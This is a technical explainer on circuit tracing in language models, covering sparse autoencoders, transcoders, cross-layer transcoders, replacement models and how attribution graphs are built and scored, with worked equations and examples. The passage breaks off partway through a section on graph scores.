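# Circuit Tracing in Language Models: Attribution Graphs, the Open-Source Tools, and Their Limits for Safety

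## What is circuit tracing, and what question does it answer?

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining how a language model arrived at a particular output. Researchers rewrite part of the model in units that a person can name, run it on a single prompt, and draw an attribution graph, which shows how those units affected one another between the prompt and the next word. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the method on 27 March 2025 in two companion papers, and open-source tools followed in May. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. Both papers belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what neural networks compute.

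Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". A person would probably get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model may do the same, or it may have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in its training data and skipped the step through Texas. Both would produce "Austin", so the output alone can't show which explanation is right.

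### The parts of a transformer

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the standard design for language models. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

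Two kinds of layer read from the stream and write to it. An attention layer consists of several parallel heads, each of which copies information from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one. In the Dallas prompt, the model must produce the answer at the last token, "is", so information about "Dallas" and "capital" has to reach that position, and only attention heads can carry it there. Elhage and colleagues showed that a head has two separable parts. One sets the attention pattern, the weights that determine which tokens the head copies from, and the other determines what the head reads at those tokens and how it writes it at the destination.

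An MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) works within a single token position. It feeds the stream through a wide bank of neurons, each of which sums its inputs and applies a nonlinear function, and it adds the result back. For layer $l$ and token $t$, the whole scheme fits in two lines:

$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}, \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\big)$$

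Here $x_{\text{pre}}$ and $x_{\text{mid}}$ are the stream before and after the layer's attention heads $h$ write to it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at "is" into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token, and here "Austin" had the highest logit.

Since each layer only adds to the residual stream, the final stream is a sum of the layers' outputs, and a researcher can examine each term separately. It is harder to trace the computation inside the MLP layers.

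### Why single neurons are hard to read

Some neurons have one clear meaning, but many do not, even though the neuron looks like the natural unit to name. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They concluded that these things do not share some subtle property, because the images they generated to excite the neuron showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Language models have such neurons too. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reports one that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

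A neuron of this kind is called polysemantic. Polysemanticity makes neurons hard to label, and it makes the connections between them even harder to follow. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations, and nobody can consider them one at a time.

Superposition is the proposed cause. On this hypothesis, a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. Just 512 neurons form 130,816 different pairs, and larger groups add many more combinations. But the concepts then overlap, and two that are active together interfere. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explains that a model can still benefit from superposition if each concept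 is active only rarely, because interference is then rare too. Without that sparsity, interference cancels the benefit.

If only a few concepts are active at any moment, it should be possible to undo the mixing by finding a large enough set of directions that each pattern of neuron activity is a sum of just a few of them. Finding such a set is a known mathematical problem called sparse dictionary learning, and in 2023 several groups used a small auxiliary network to tackle it.

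### From autoencoders to transcoders

That network is the sparse autoencoder. It takes a vector $x$ of activations from the model, expands it into a much longer list $f$ of feature activations, and tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D f, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, $W_E$ and $W_D$ are the weights that encode and decode, and $b_E$ is a constant offset. The first term of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes feature activity, so that most features stay at zero on any given token, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, but name each feature after training by reading the texts on which it is most active. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Towards Monosemanticity*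 to extract interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Anthropic's summary of that work, also titled *Towards monosemanticity*, reports that a layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 features.

An autoencoder shows what the model represents at one point. A circuit also needs an account of how one feature causes another, and the MLP layers again make this difficult. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain why in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. An autoencoder feature is typically a mixture of many neurons, so the path from a feature before an MLP layer to a feature after it runs through all those neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A researcher can still measure the effect on one prompt, but the result holds only for that prompt. For example, if a test shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, it doesn't show whether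 an English surname would also activate it, or whether the later feature stays inactive on other prompts with a Polish surname.

A transcoder removes the obstacle with one change to the training target. It has the same architecture as a sparse autoencoder, but it receives the input of an MLP layer and has to reproduce that layer's output:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

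where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output and $z$ its feature activations. The autoencoder models a representation; the transcoder models a computation, and can take the place of the layer that performs it. Each feature has an encoder vector $e$, which determines how strongly the feature responds to the stream, and a decoder vector $d$, which is what the feature adds to the stream when active. The direct contribution of feature $i$ to the input of feature $j$ in a later layer, at the same token, is then

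$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The activation $z_i$ depends on the prompt, but the dot product depends only on the trained weights. A researcher can therefore look up how strongly the English surname feature connects to the later feature without searching for a prompt that contains an English surname.

A transcoder makes an MLP layer's computation easier to interpret, even though it contains a nonlinearity of its own, the ReLU. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this point. The ReLU acts on features, only a few of which are active at a time and most of which have a clear meaning, whereas the nonlinearity in an MLP layer acts on neurons, which have no clear meaning. Researchers can therefore name each feature and trace the connections between features, which are linear and stay constant from prompt to prompt.

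Transcoders only approximate the model's computation, and Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much this affects its output. In three models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders disturbed next-token predictions as little as sparse autoencoders did at equal sparsity, or less. The comparison may favor transcoders, because the team chose the learning rate for both by searching on transcoders only. The team also tried to interpret 50 random features of each kind without knowing which kind each was, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features.

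Another experiment, by Dunefsky and colleagues, bears more directly on circuits. They picked random features in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and tried to infer what each one meant from its connections, without reading any text that activates it. They traced one feature's inputs back to features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening parenthesis, and guessed that it marks semicolons inside parenthetical citations. The texts that activated it most confirmed the guess. This is a modest success on a small model, but the researchers made their guess before they saw those texts.

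### The question, and its neighbours

Circuit tracing is meant to identify the intermediate steps inside a model that led from a particular prompt to a particular output token. Each step is a feature that is active at a particular layer and token. A feature contributed to the output to the extent that it affects the output token's logit, either directly or through other features.

For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found a path from "Dallas" through features for Texas to features that promote the word "Austin". They also found a second path from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses the Texas features. Both accounts of the answer were therefore partly right, and the two paths operate in parallel. The graph describes the rewritten model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether the downstream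 features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

One familiar question that sounds similar is which words of the prompt mattered most. A score for each word would presumably put "Dallas" and "capital" near the top whether the model first worked out that Dallas is in Texas or recited a memorised ending. The scores cover only words in the prompt, so they can't show an intermediate step such as Texas.

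A probe, a small classifier that reads one property from a model's internal activations, can find such a step. A probe for Texas might well show that the model represents Texas by the time it reaches "is", but not whether the model then uses Texas to get to Austin. Ge and colleagues note that a probe also finds only what somebody thought to look for. The blog Astral Codex Ten adds that a probe inherits the biases of its examples, since a model may represent the same concept differently in contexts that the researchers left out. Transcoder features do not depend on a predefined list of concepts, so attribution graphs can suggest hypotheses as well as test them.

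If asked how it reached its answer, the model would generate its reply through a new computation, and that reply might not accurately describe the earlier one. Researchers have documented chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before or with its answer) that misstate how the model reached the answer. In the Dallas case, there is no written reasoning to inspect, because "Austin" is the first token the model produces.

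Circuit tracing is used to study how a model produces its output on a particular prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces" in a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds any two numbers. The method also takes attention patterns as given. It follows the information that an attention head carries from "Dallas" to "is" without explaining why the head attended to "Dallas".

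### From vision circuits to the papers of 2025

The word "circuit" comes from work on image models. Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a set of features and the weighted connections between them, and they read simple algorithms off those weights. For example, they found a car detector that combines detectors for wheels and windows. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues extended this approach to transformers, but only to toy models with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers. They acknowledged much less success with MLP layers and considered this a major weakness of the work.

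Other researchers used coarser units, whole components of the model, and studied them mainly with activation patching. For example, one might run the model a second time with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", copy the activation of a single attention head from that run into the original one, and see whether the answer moves from Austin towards Sacramento. If it does, the head matters for this behaviour. Conmy and colleagues automated the search in 2023 with a procedure that patches recursively through the network. Because every patch requires a full run of the model, others developed attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients.

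*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) illustrates the resolution with GPT-2, where a typical graph has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers as its nodes. The circuit is a subset of these nodes. Such a graph shows which components are involved in a behaviour, but not what passes between them. A large component also plays many unrelated roles in other contexts.

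Transcoders let researchers build circuits from units with meanings again. Two groups had proposed the idea in passing, under the names "predicting future activations" and "MLP stretchers". Ge and colleagues then used transcoders to build circuits in May 2024, as did Dunefsky and colleagues in June 2024. Both teams fixed the attention patterns of a given prompt, which made the effects between features linear, and worked backwards from an output or a chosen feature to its causes. Ge and colleagues studied brackets, repeated phrases and the choice between two names in GPT-2 small.

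Ameisen and colleagues present their method as an extension of this work, with four main additions. One is a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A concept that would otherwise need near-duplicate features in successive layers can then appear as a single node. Another is error nodes, which represent whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. Ge and colleagues had removed these from the graph because nobody can interpret them, but keeping them shows how much of an answer comes from sources the graph doesn't explain.

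The pruning method also changed. Dunefsky and colleagues kept only the strongest contributors at each step as they traced backward, a greedy rule that can drop a feature whose effect builds up over many weak paths. Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their total influence on the output over all paths. A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so they built an interactive interface where researchers can follow a path, look up the texts that activate a feature, and group related features into one.

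The models studied also grew, from at most 1.4 billion parameters to a commercial model, for which Anthropic trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. But an attribution graph is valid for only one prompt, whereas the circuits of 2020 consisted of connections between neurons in a vision model that are the same for every image. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that circuit research has yet to reach its goal of finding units and connections that hold across all inputs.

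## How is a model rewritten in features that people can read?

Anthropic's procedure has two stages, and only the second is specific to a single prompt. Researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder that works on any text and replace the model's MLP layers with it. The resulting replacement model does not match the original closely enough to explain a particular answer. For each prompt they study, researchers therefore build a corrected version, called the local replacement model, which reproduces the original's output exactly. Attribution graphs describe the local model.

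### The cross-layer transcoder

A cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, has one layer of features for each MLP layer of the model. A feature reads the residual stream at its own layer $\ell$, and its activation there is an entry in the list

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big)$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at one token, and each row of $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ is the encoder vector of one feature. Multiplying the two gives each feature a preactivation $h$, a score for how well the stream matches the pattern that the feature detects. JumpReLU then applies a threshold $\theta$:

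$$\text{JumpReLU}(h) = \begin{cases} h & \text{if } h > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

JumpReLU switches off features that match only weakly and leaves strong matches at their full value. An ordinary ReLU would leave a weakly matching feature slightly active.

The second step rebuilds the MLP outputs. If $y^{\ell}$ is what the original MLP in layer $\ell$ adds to the stream, the CLT's estimate of it is

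$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The estimate for layer 3, for example, has three terms, one each for the features that read at layers 1, 2 and 3. Each pair of layers has its own decoder matrix, so a feature that reads at layer 1 can write one vector at layer 3 and a different one at layer 10. Ameisen and colleagues found that some features contribute mainly to one or a few layers, some write strongly all the way to the last layer, and most fall somewhere in between.

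Training minimizes the sum of two losses. One measures how far the estimates are from the true MLP outputs, over all layers at once:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big\|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\big\|^2$$

All features therefore train together, and the CLT has to match every layer's output, which is a stricter demand than matching the model's final answer. The other loss keeps most features inactive:

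$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\big(c \cdot \|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\| \cdot a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of features per layer, and $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ is all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ joined end to end. The tanh function rises from zero and flattens out at 1, so when a strongly active feature becomes stronger, the penalty barely increases. The penalty therefore roughly counts active features, whereas the sparse autoencoder's penalty grows in proportion to their activations. The constant $c$ determines how soon the curve flattens, and $\lambda$ determines how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy.

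The blog post *One Nonlinearity Left* explains why the penalty includes the decoder norm. If the penalty depended on activations alone, training could lower it by halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector, without changing the output or switching off any feature. Multiplying each activation by the norm of its decoder vector keeps the penalty the same under this rescaling.

Other activation functions also work. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared several on GPT-2 for their joint review, and JumpReLU did best for CLTs by a small margin. But JumpReLU needs careful tuning, and poor settings leave many dead features, which never activate. TopK is simpler: it keeps the $K$ highest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so researchers choose the sparsity directly.

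Anthropic trained CLTs of several sizes on two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer research model. The largest for each compare as follows:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features, all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Training text | pretraining data | pretraining and fine-tuning data |
| Normalized reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
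| Active features per token (average) | 88 | 235 |

In both cases, fewer than one feature in 100,000 is active on a typical token. The Haiku CLT has three times as many features as the other, and more of them are active on a typical token, yet its error is nearly twice as large. A likely reason is that Haiku represents many more concepts. Ameisen and colleagues attribute part of the error to dictionaries too small to hold a feature for every concept a model might represent.

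### Can people read the features?

Features in the early layers mostly respond to particular words or phrases. Features in later layers are more abstract, such as one that is active on text about the danger of mixing common cleaning chemicals. Others are easiest to recognize by their effect on the output, such as a "say a capital" feature that raises the logits of the names of US state capitals. Some features remain polysemantic, especially in early layers. One is active on the word "rhythm", Michael Jordan and several other unrelated things.

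To measure readability on a larger scale, Ameisen and colleagues used Claude as the reader. They took two random features, showed Claude the texts that activate each most strongly, and asked which of the two a new text belonged to. They also had Claude write pairs of prompts that differ in one key respect. They then showed Claude example texts for a feature that was active on only one of the two prompts, and asked it to guess which prompt that was.

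Larger CLTs scored higher on both tests, though they had also trained for longer. CLTs scored higher than per-layer transcoders of the kind Dunefsky and colleagues trained, and both scored much higher than individual neurons. The tests only require a reader to tell features apart using examples, which is easier than naming a feature correctly, so the scores are weak evidence that the labels in a graph are right.

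### The replacement model

Researchers can use a trained CLT in place of the model's MLP layers. At each layer $\ell$, they compute the activations of the features that read from the residual stream there, then replace the MLP's output with $\hat{y}^{\ell}$, the sum of what these features and those in earlier layers write to that layer. The attention heads work as usual and compute their attention patterns from the altered residual stream.

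Ameisen and colleagues tested how often the replacement model and the original had the same most likely next token. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the two agreed on 50% of the test prompts. Agreement was lower for smaller CLTs, and also for per-layer transcoders with the same number of features.

The 50% figure depends on how the prompts were chosen, so it does not estimate agreement on ordinary text. The team drew short passages at random from the Pile, a public text dataset, after removing its books, and kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with a confidence below 80%. The confidence limit makes the test harder by excluding tokens so easy to guess that a crude imitation would probably get them right too. Requiring a correct prediction may make the test easier, since models tend to be less certain where they are wrong, and a small error in the imitation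 can then change the top token.

Ameisen and colleagues call the result remarkable, whereas the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the outputs match on "only about 50%" of prompts. Both reactions are reasonable. It is surprising that a model can have all its MLP layers replaced and still choose the same word about half the time. But on the other prompts, the replacement model gives a different answer, so the steps that led to it can't explain the original model's answer.

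The main difficulty is that errors compound. If the estimate for layer 3 is slightly off, layer 4 computes its features from a slightly wrong stream and adds its own error. The CLT is also poorly prepared for such streams because it was trained only on those from the original model.

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations* (2026) reports results on an image model that fit this explanation. When transcoders replaced only the last few MLP layers, the model performed almost as well as before. When they replaced all of them for every part of the image, performance dropped. Compounding may not be the only cause, since the early layers also seem harder to imitate.

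### The local replacement model

To explain a particular answer, researchers need a version of the model that gives that answer. They run the original model once on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization denominators. The denominators come from a step that the previous section's equations left out. Before a layer reads the residual stream, the model rescales the stream to a standard size by dividing it by a number that depends on the stream itself.

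Ameisen and colleagues then change the replacement model in two ways. They freeze the attention patterns and denominators at the recorded values, so the model no longer computes them. They also calculate the CLT's error at every layer $\ell$ and token $t$ and add it back as a constant:

$$e_t^{\ell} = y_t^{\ell} - \hat{y}_t^{\ell}, \qquad \text{new output} = \hat{y}_t^{\ell} + e_t^{\ell} = y_t^{\ell}$$

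For this calculation, $\hat{y}_t^{\ell}$ comes from running the CLT on the original model's residual stream. If one entry of an MLP's output is 2.0 and the features contribute a total of 1.7 to it, the error term for that entry is 0.3.

The local replacement model now matches the original exactly, and one can check this layer by layer. The first layer receives the same token vectors in both models. Its attention heads use the recorded attention patterns and denominators, so they copy the same information. The CLT features then receive the same stream and have the same activations as when the researchers calculated the errors. Features and error terms therefore add up to the true MLP output. This gives the second layer the correct stream, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer up to the logits.

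The match would be exact however good or bad the CLT was. Even if every feature were zero on every token, the error terms would make up the difference by containing the entire output of the MLP layers. The exact match therefore isn't evidence that the features explain the answer. The reconstruction errors of 11.5% and 21.7% are still there, in the error terms. In an attribution graph, these terms become error nodes, which affect later features but have no inputs of their own, so a researcher can't trace an answer back past them.

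Freezing also simplifies how features affect one another. In the original model, any addition to the stream changes the denominators and may change where later heads attend, so its effect on a later feature depends on everything else in the stream. With the denominators and attention patterns frozen, an early feature's direct contribution to a later feature's preactivation is proportional to the early feature's activation. The only nonlinearity left is the JumpReLU threshold.

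Ameisen and colleagues describe the rewritten model as a large neural network that spans all the tokens of the prompt. Its inputs are the tokens, its neurons are the active features, and the error terms act as constant offsets. The weight between two features is a sum over every path from one to the other through the residual stream and the attention heads.

*One Nonlinearity Left* includes a numerical check on a toy network with eight layers, 96 features per layer and no attention. Freezing the denominators did not change the preactivations, and each preactivation equalled the sum of its incoming contributions to within a rounding error of about $10^{-15}$. This breakdown is therefore exact within the local replacement model, whereas methods that use gradients of the original model only approximate that model's behavior.

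The rewritten model is guaranteed to match the original only as long as nobody changes anything. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. The match therefore doesn't guarantee that the two models will react alike when a researcher suppresses a feature.

### Cross-layer or per-layer?

The same construction works with a per-layer transcoder, or PLT, in which each feature writes only to the layer it reads from. Its estimate of the MLP output has a single term, $\hat{y}^{\ell} = W_{dec}^{\ell}\, a^{\ell}$. PLTs are simpler and keep the original model's division into layers, so CLTs are worth using only if their benefits outweigh their added complexity.

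The main argument for CLTs is that models often write the same information at several layers. In many models, the magnitude of the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer. Because normalization divides by that magnitude, information from an early layer fades unless later layers write it again more strongly. PLTs need a new feature for every repetition, and a CLT merges these near-duplicates.

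Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark". The PLT graph contains a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, while the CLT graph replaces them all with features in layer 1. A shorter path is easier to read and less fragile, because a single missing feature in a long chain prevents researchers from tracing it further back. However, a CLT may hide a step-by-step process that really happens in the model.

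The team also lists an average path length of 2.3 for a CLT and 3.7 for PLTs, with 10 million features each. These are most likely averages over the paths within each of two graphs for the same prompt, an analogy about capitals, because the original paper gives the figures next to links to those graphs. *One Nonlinearity Left* nevertheless presents them as a general result. Ameisen and colleagues also compared CLTs and PLTs over a dataset of prompts, plotting how much influence travels along paths of each length. This comparison also favors CLTs, but 2.3 and 3.7 don't measure the size of that advantage.

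The same caution applies to the replacement scores of 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for the PLTs. This score is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace through features back to the prompt rather than to an error node. Both scores come from graphs for a single prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone".

CLTs need far more parameters. Both designs have the same encoders, but a CLT feature at layer $\ell$ needs a decoder vector for each of the $L - \ell + 1$ layers it can write to. For an equal number of features per layer, the ratio of decoder parameters is

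$$\frac{L(L+1)/2}{L} = \frac{L+1}{2}$$

The 18-layer model has no MLP in its first layer, so its CLT has 17 layers. This CLT has nine times as many decoder parameters as PLTs with the same number of features. For a model with 32 MLP layers, it would have 16.5 times as many.

For outsiders, the more practical question is what training costs. Ameisen and colleagues estimated this for Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google:

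| Model | Features | Training tokens | Operations | Time on H100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ | about 210 hours |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ | about 3,844 hours |

On a machine with eight of these GPUs, the smaller run would take a little over a day and the larger one about 20 days. The larger run needs 18 times as much GPU time for a model 4.5 times the size. More features and tokens account for a factor of 7.5, and the rest comes from the larger model's greater width and depth.

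These are estimates, but Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report an actual run with an open-source library in *CLT-Forge*. They trained a CLT on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours.

Storage can be a bigger obstacle than computing time. Researchers usually save the model's activations and shuffle them before training, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the activations for a billion tokens from a Llama model of this size take up more than 130 terabytes. Draye and colleagues cut their storage from about 20 terabytes to about 4 by saving numbers at lower precision and compressing them, which introduced a 12.5% error in the stored activations.

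Shuffling may not be necessary. Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs trained without it were significantly worse, but Lindsey and colleagues found that leaving it out had little effect on the final result, although it made training less stable.

Ameisen and colleagues found that, at the same training cost, CLTs did better than PLTs on some measures and about equally well on others, because a CLT needs fewer features to reach a given quality. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two on GPT-2 with roughly equal numbers of parameters, which allowed the PLTs four times as many features per layer. The CLTs still generally had higher replacement scores at the same sparsity, but the PLTs were not dramatically worse. In the vision experiments, the two performed almost identically as replacements for MLP layers. CLTs thus seem to help more by simplifying the graphs than by imitating the model more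 closely, and a group with little computing power loses relatively little by using PLTs.

Designs that need less compute have had mixed results. Lindsey and colleagues gave PLTs a skip connection, a linear map from a layer's input to its output. This lowered the reconstruction error on GPT-2 but did not improve the replacement score. They suspect that the skip connections pass on errors from earlier layers.

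The team also fine-tuned a transcoder of this kind on the replacement model's final predictions. This reduced the KL divergence between the replacement model's predictions and the original's from 0.33 to 0.20, but it also lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705, meaning the graphs became slightly less complete. Draye and colleagues tried training directly for the replacement score and found the results unstable and noisy. Reconstruction error therefore remains the usual training target, although it is only a proxy for how much of an answer the features can explain.

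## How is the graph for one prompt computed, pruned and tested?

Even for a short prompt, the local replacement model contains hundreds of active features and far more connections between them than anyone can read. Researchers therefore compute the connections, keep those that matter most for the output, label what is left, and test this explanation on the original model.

Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate the procedure with the name of an invented organization. They gave their 18-layer research model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it predicted "DAG" with 99% probability, completing the acronym NDAG. Since "DAG" is a single token, the model had to combine the initials of three words before outputting it.

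### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has four types of node, which Ameisen and colleagues define as follows:

- *Output nodes* are candidate next tokens. The graph includes the most probable ones until they cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. Fewer than three are usually enough.
- *Feature nodes* are active features. A feature that is active at two tokens has two nodes, and an inactive feature has none.
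- *Embedding nodes* are the vectors that the prompt's tokens start with.
- *Error nodes* are the parts of the MLP outputs that the transcoder failed to reconstruct, one for each layer and token.

Some later graphs have a fifth type of node, which represents features in the attention layers. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents graphs of this kind from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University.

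An edge leads from a source node $s$ to a target node $t$ at a later layer, at the same token or a later one. Embeddings, features and errors can be sources, but only features and outputs can be targets. The weight of an edge from a feature is

$$\text{edge}(s \to t) = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the amount by which the target's preactivation rises when the source's activation rises by one and no other feature changes. For a cross-layer transcoder, this second factor is a sum over the layers $\ell$ at which the source writes before the target reads:

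$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{dec,s}^{\ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell}\, W_{enc,t}$$

Here $W_{dec,s}^{\ell}$ is the vector that the source writes at layer $\ell$, and $W_{enc,t}$ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ describes how the residual stream at the source's token and layer $\ell$ affects the stream that the target reads, summed over every route between the two. At each layer, a route either stays at its token or passes through an attention head to a later token. Each head on the route multiplies the vector by the recorded attention weight and by a fixed matrix that determines what the head copies.

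In the acronym prompt, a feature at "Digital" can affect a feature at the final "N" only through attention heads. If both features were at the same token, the first could also affect the second through the residual stream, as in the transcoder formula of Dunefsky and colleagues.

Researchers compute these routes together by running the original model backward from the target's encoder vector, much as in training, but with the gradient blocked at the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalization denominators. This produces a vector for every earlier layer and token. A source's contribution to the target is the dot product of that vector with what the source writes at that layer and token, so one backward pass gives all the target's incoming edges.

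The number of backward passes therefore grows with the number of active features, and so with the length of the prompt. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts the method to diffusion models, reports that tracing only the direct sources of a typical feature in layer 15 takes about 10,000 passes for an image of 1,024 tokens. Both *DifFRACT* and Ameisen and colleagues avoid computing the full graph. They start at the output, estimate which of the nodes found so far have the most influence, and trace back only from those. Features that they find but do not trace count as errors.

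### Why the incoming edges add up

The incoming edges of a feature account for its whole preactivation, which is the dot product of its encoder vector with the residual stream:

$$h_t = W_{enc,t} \cdot x$$

The stream $x$ is a sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. In the local replacement model, each MLP output is a sum of what features write plus an error term. The output of each attention head is a weighted sum of what it reads from the streams of the current and earlier tokens, since the weights are now constants. Those streams are in turn sums of embeddings, MLP outputs and head outputs. If one keeps replacing each head's output in this way, only embeddings, feature contributions and errors remain. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so

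$$h_t = \sum_{s} \text{edge}(s \to t)$$

JumpReLU leaves any value above its threshold unchanged, so for an active feature this is also the activation. A researcher can therefore select a feature and see a complete list of what made it active. For one of the features that promote acronyms containing "DA", the largest inputs come from features for "digital" (0.098) and "analyses" (0.083), followed by an error node at layer 12 (0.071). A feature for short acronyms has a negative edge (−0.020), so it lowered the activation.

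Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph leaves out any effect a node has on where a head attends. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is why the word "National" has almost no influence in the acronym graph.

### From direct effects to influence

Edges show only direct effects. A feature with no edge to the output may still affect it strongly by activating other features that do have one. Ameisen and colleagues therefore calculate each node's influence on the output along all paths through the graph.

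They first replace every edge weight with its absolute value, then divide each node's incoming edges by their total, so that they sum to 1. The results form a matrix $A$ with a row for each target and a column for each source. An entry of 0.75 means that the source supplies three quarters of the target's input, regardless of sign. The strength of a path is the product of the entries along it. The entries of $A^2$ add up the paths with two edges between each pair of nodes, those of $A^3$ the paths with three edges, and so on. The sum over all lengths is

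$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Edges only ever lead to later layers, so no path returns to its starting point and the series comes to an end. The influence of a node on the output is its entry in the output node's row of $B$. If there are several output nodes, it is an average of those entries weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

A graph small enough to work out by hand has one token E, two features F and G, and one output:

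| Target | Incoming edges | After dividing by their total |
|---|---|---|
| F | E 2.0 | E 1 |
| G | F 1.5, E 0.3, error 0.2 | F 0.75, E 0.15, error 0.10 |
| Output | G 3.0, F 0.5, error 0.5 | G 0.75, F 0.125, error 0.125 |

Feature G has an activation of 2.0, the sum of its three inputs. To find the influences, one can start at the output and work backward:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{G} &= 0.75 \\
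\text{F} &= 0.125 + 0.75 \times 0.75 = 0.6875 \\
\text{E} &= 0.6875 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.15 = 0.80 \\
\text{error} &= 0.125 + 0.75 \times 0.10 = 0.20
\end{aligned}
$$

The line for F has two terms because F affects the output both directly and through G. Most of its influence comes through G. Token E has the greatest influence, although it has no edge to the output.

Taking absolute values keeps positive and negative effects from canceling, but it also discards their signs. If the edge from F to the output were −0.5 instead of 0.5, every influence in the example would be the same. A node with high influence may therefore promote the output or suppress it, and a researcher has to check the signed edges to find out which. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) instead defines influence as a signed quantity and takes absolute values only when ranking features.

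### Two scores for a graph

Embeddings and errors are the only nodes without inputs, so every path that leads backward from the output ends at one or the other. Their influences always sum to 1, as 0.80 and 0.20 do here. The replacement score is the share that belongs to the embeddings:

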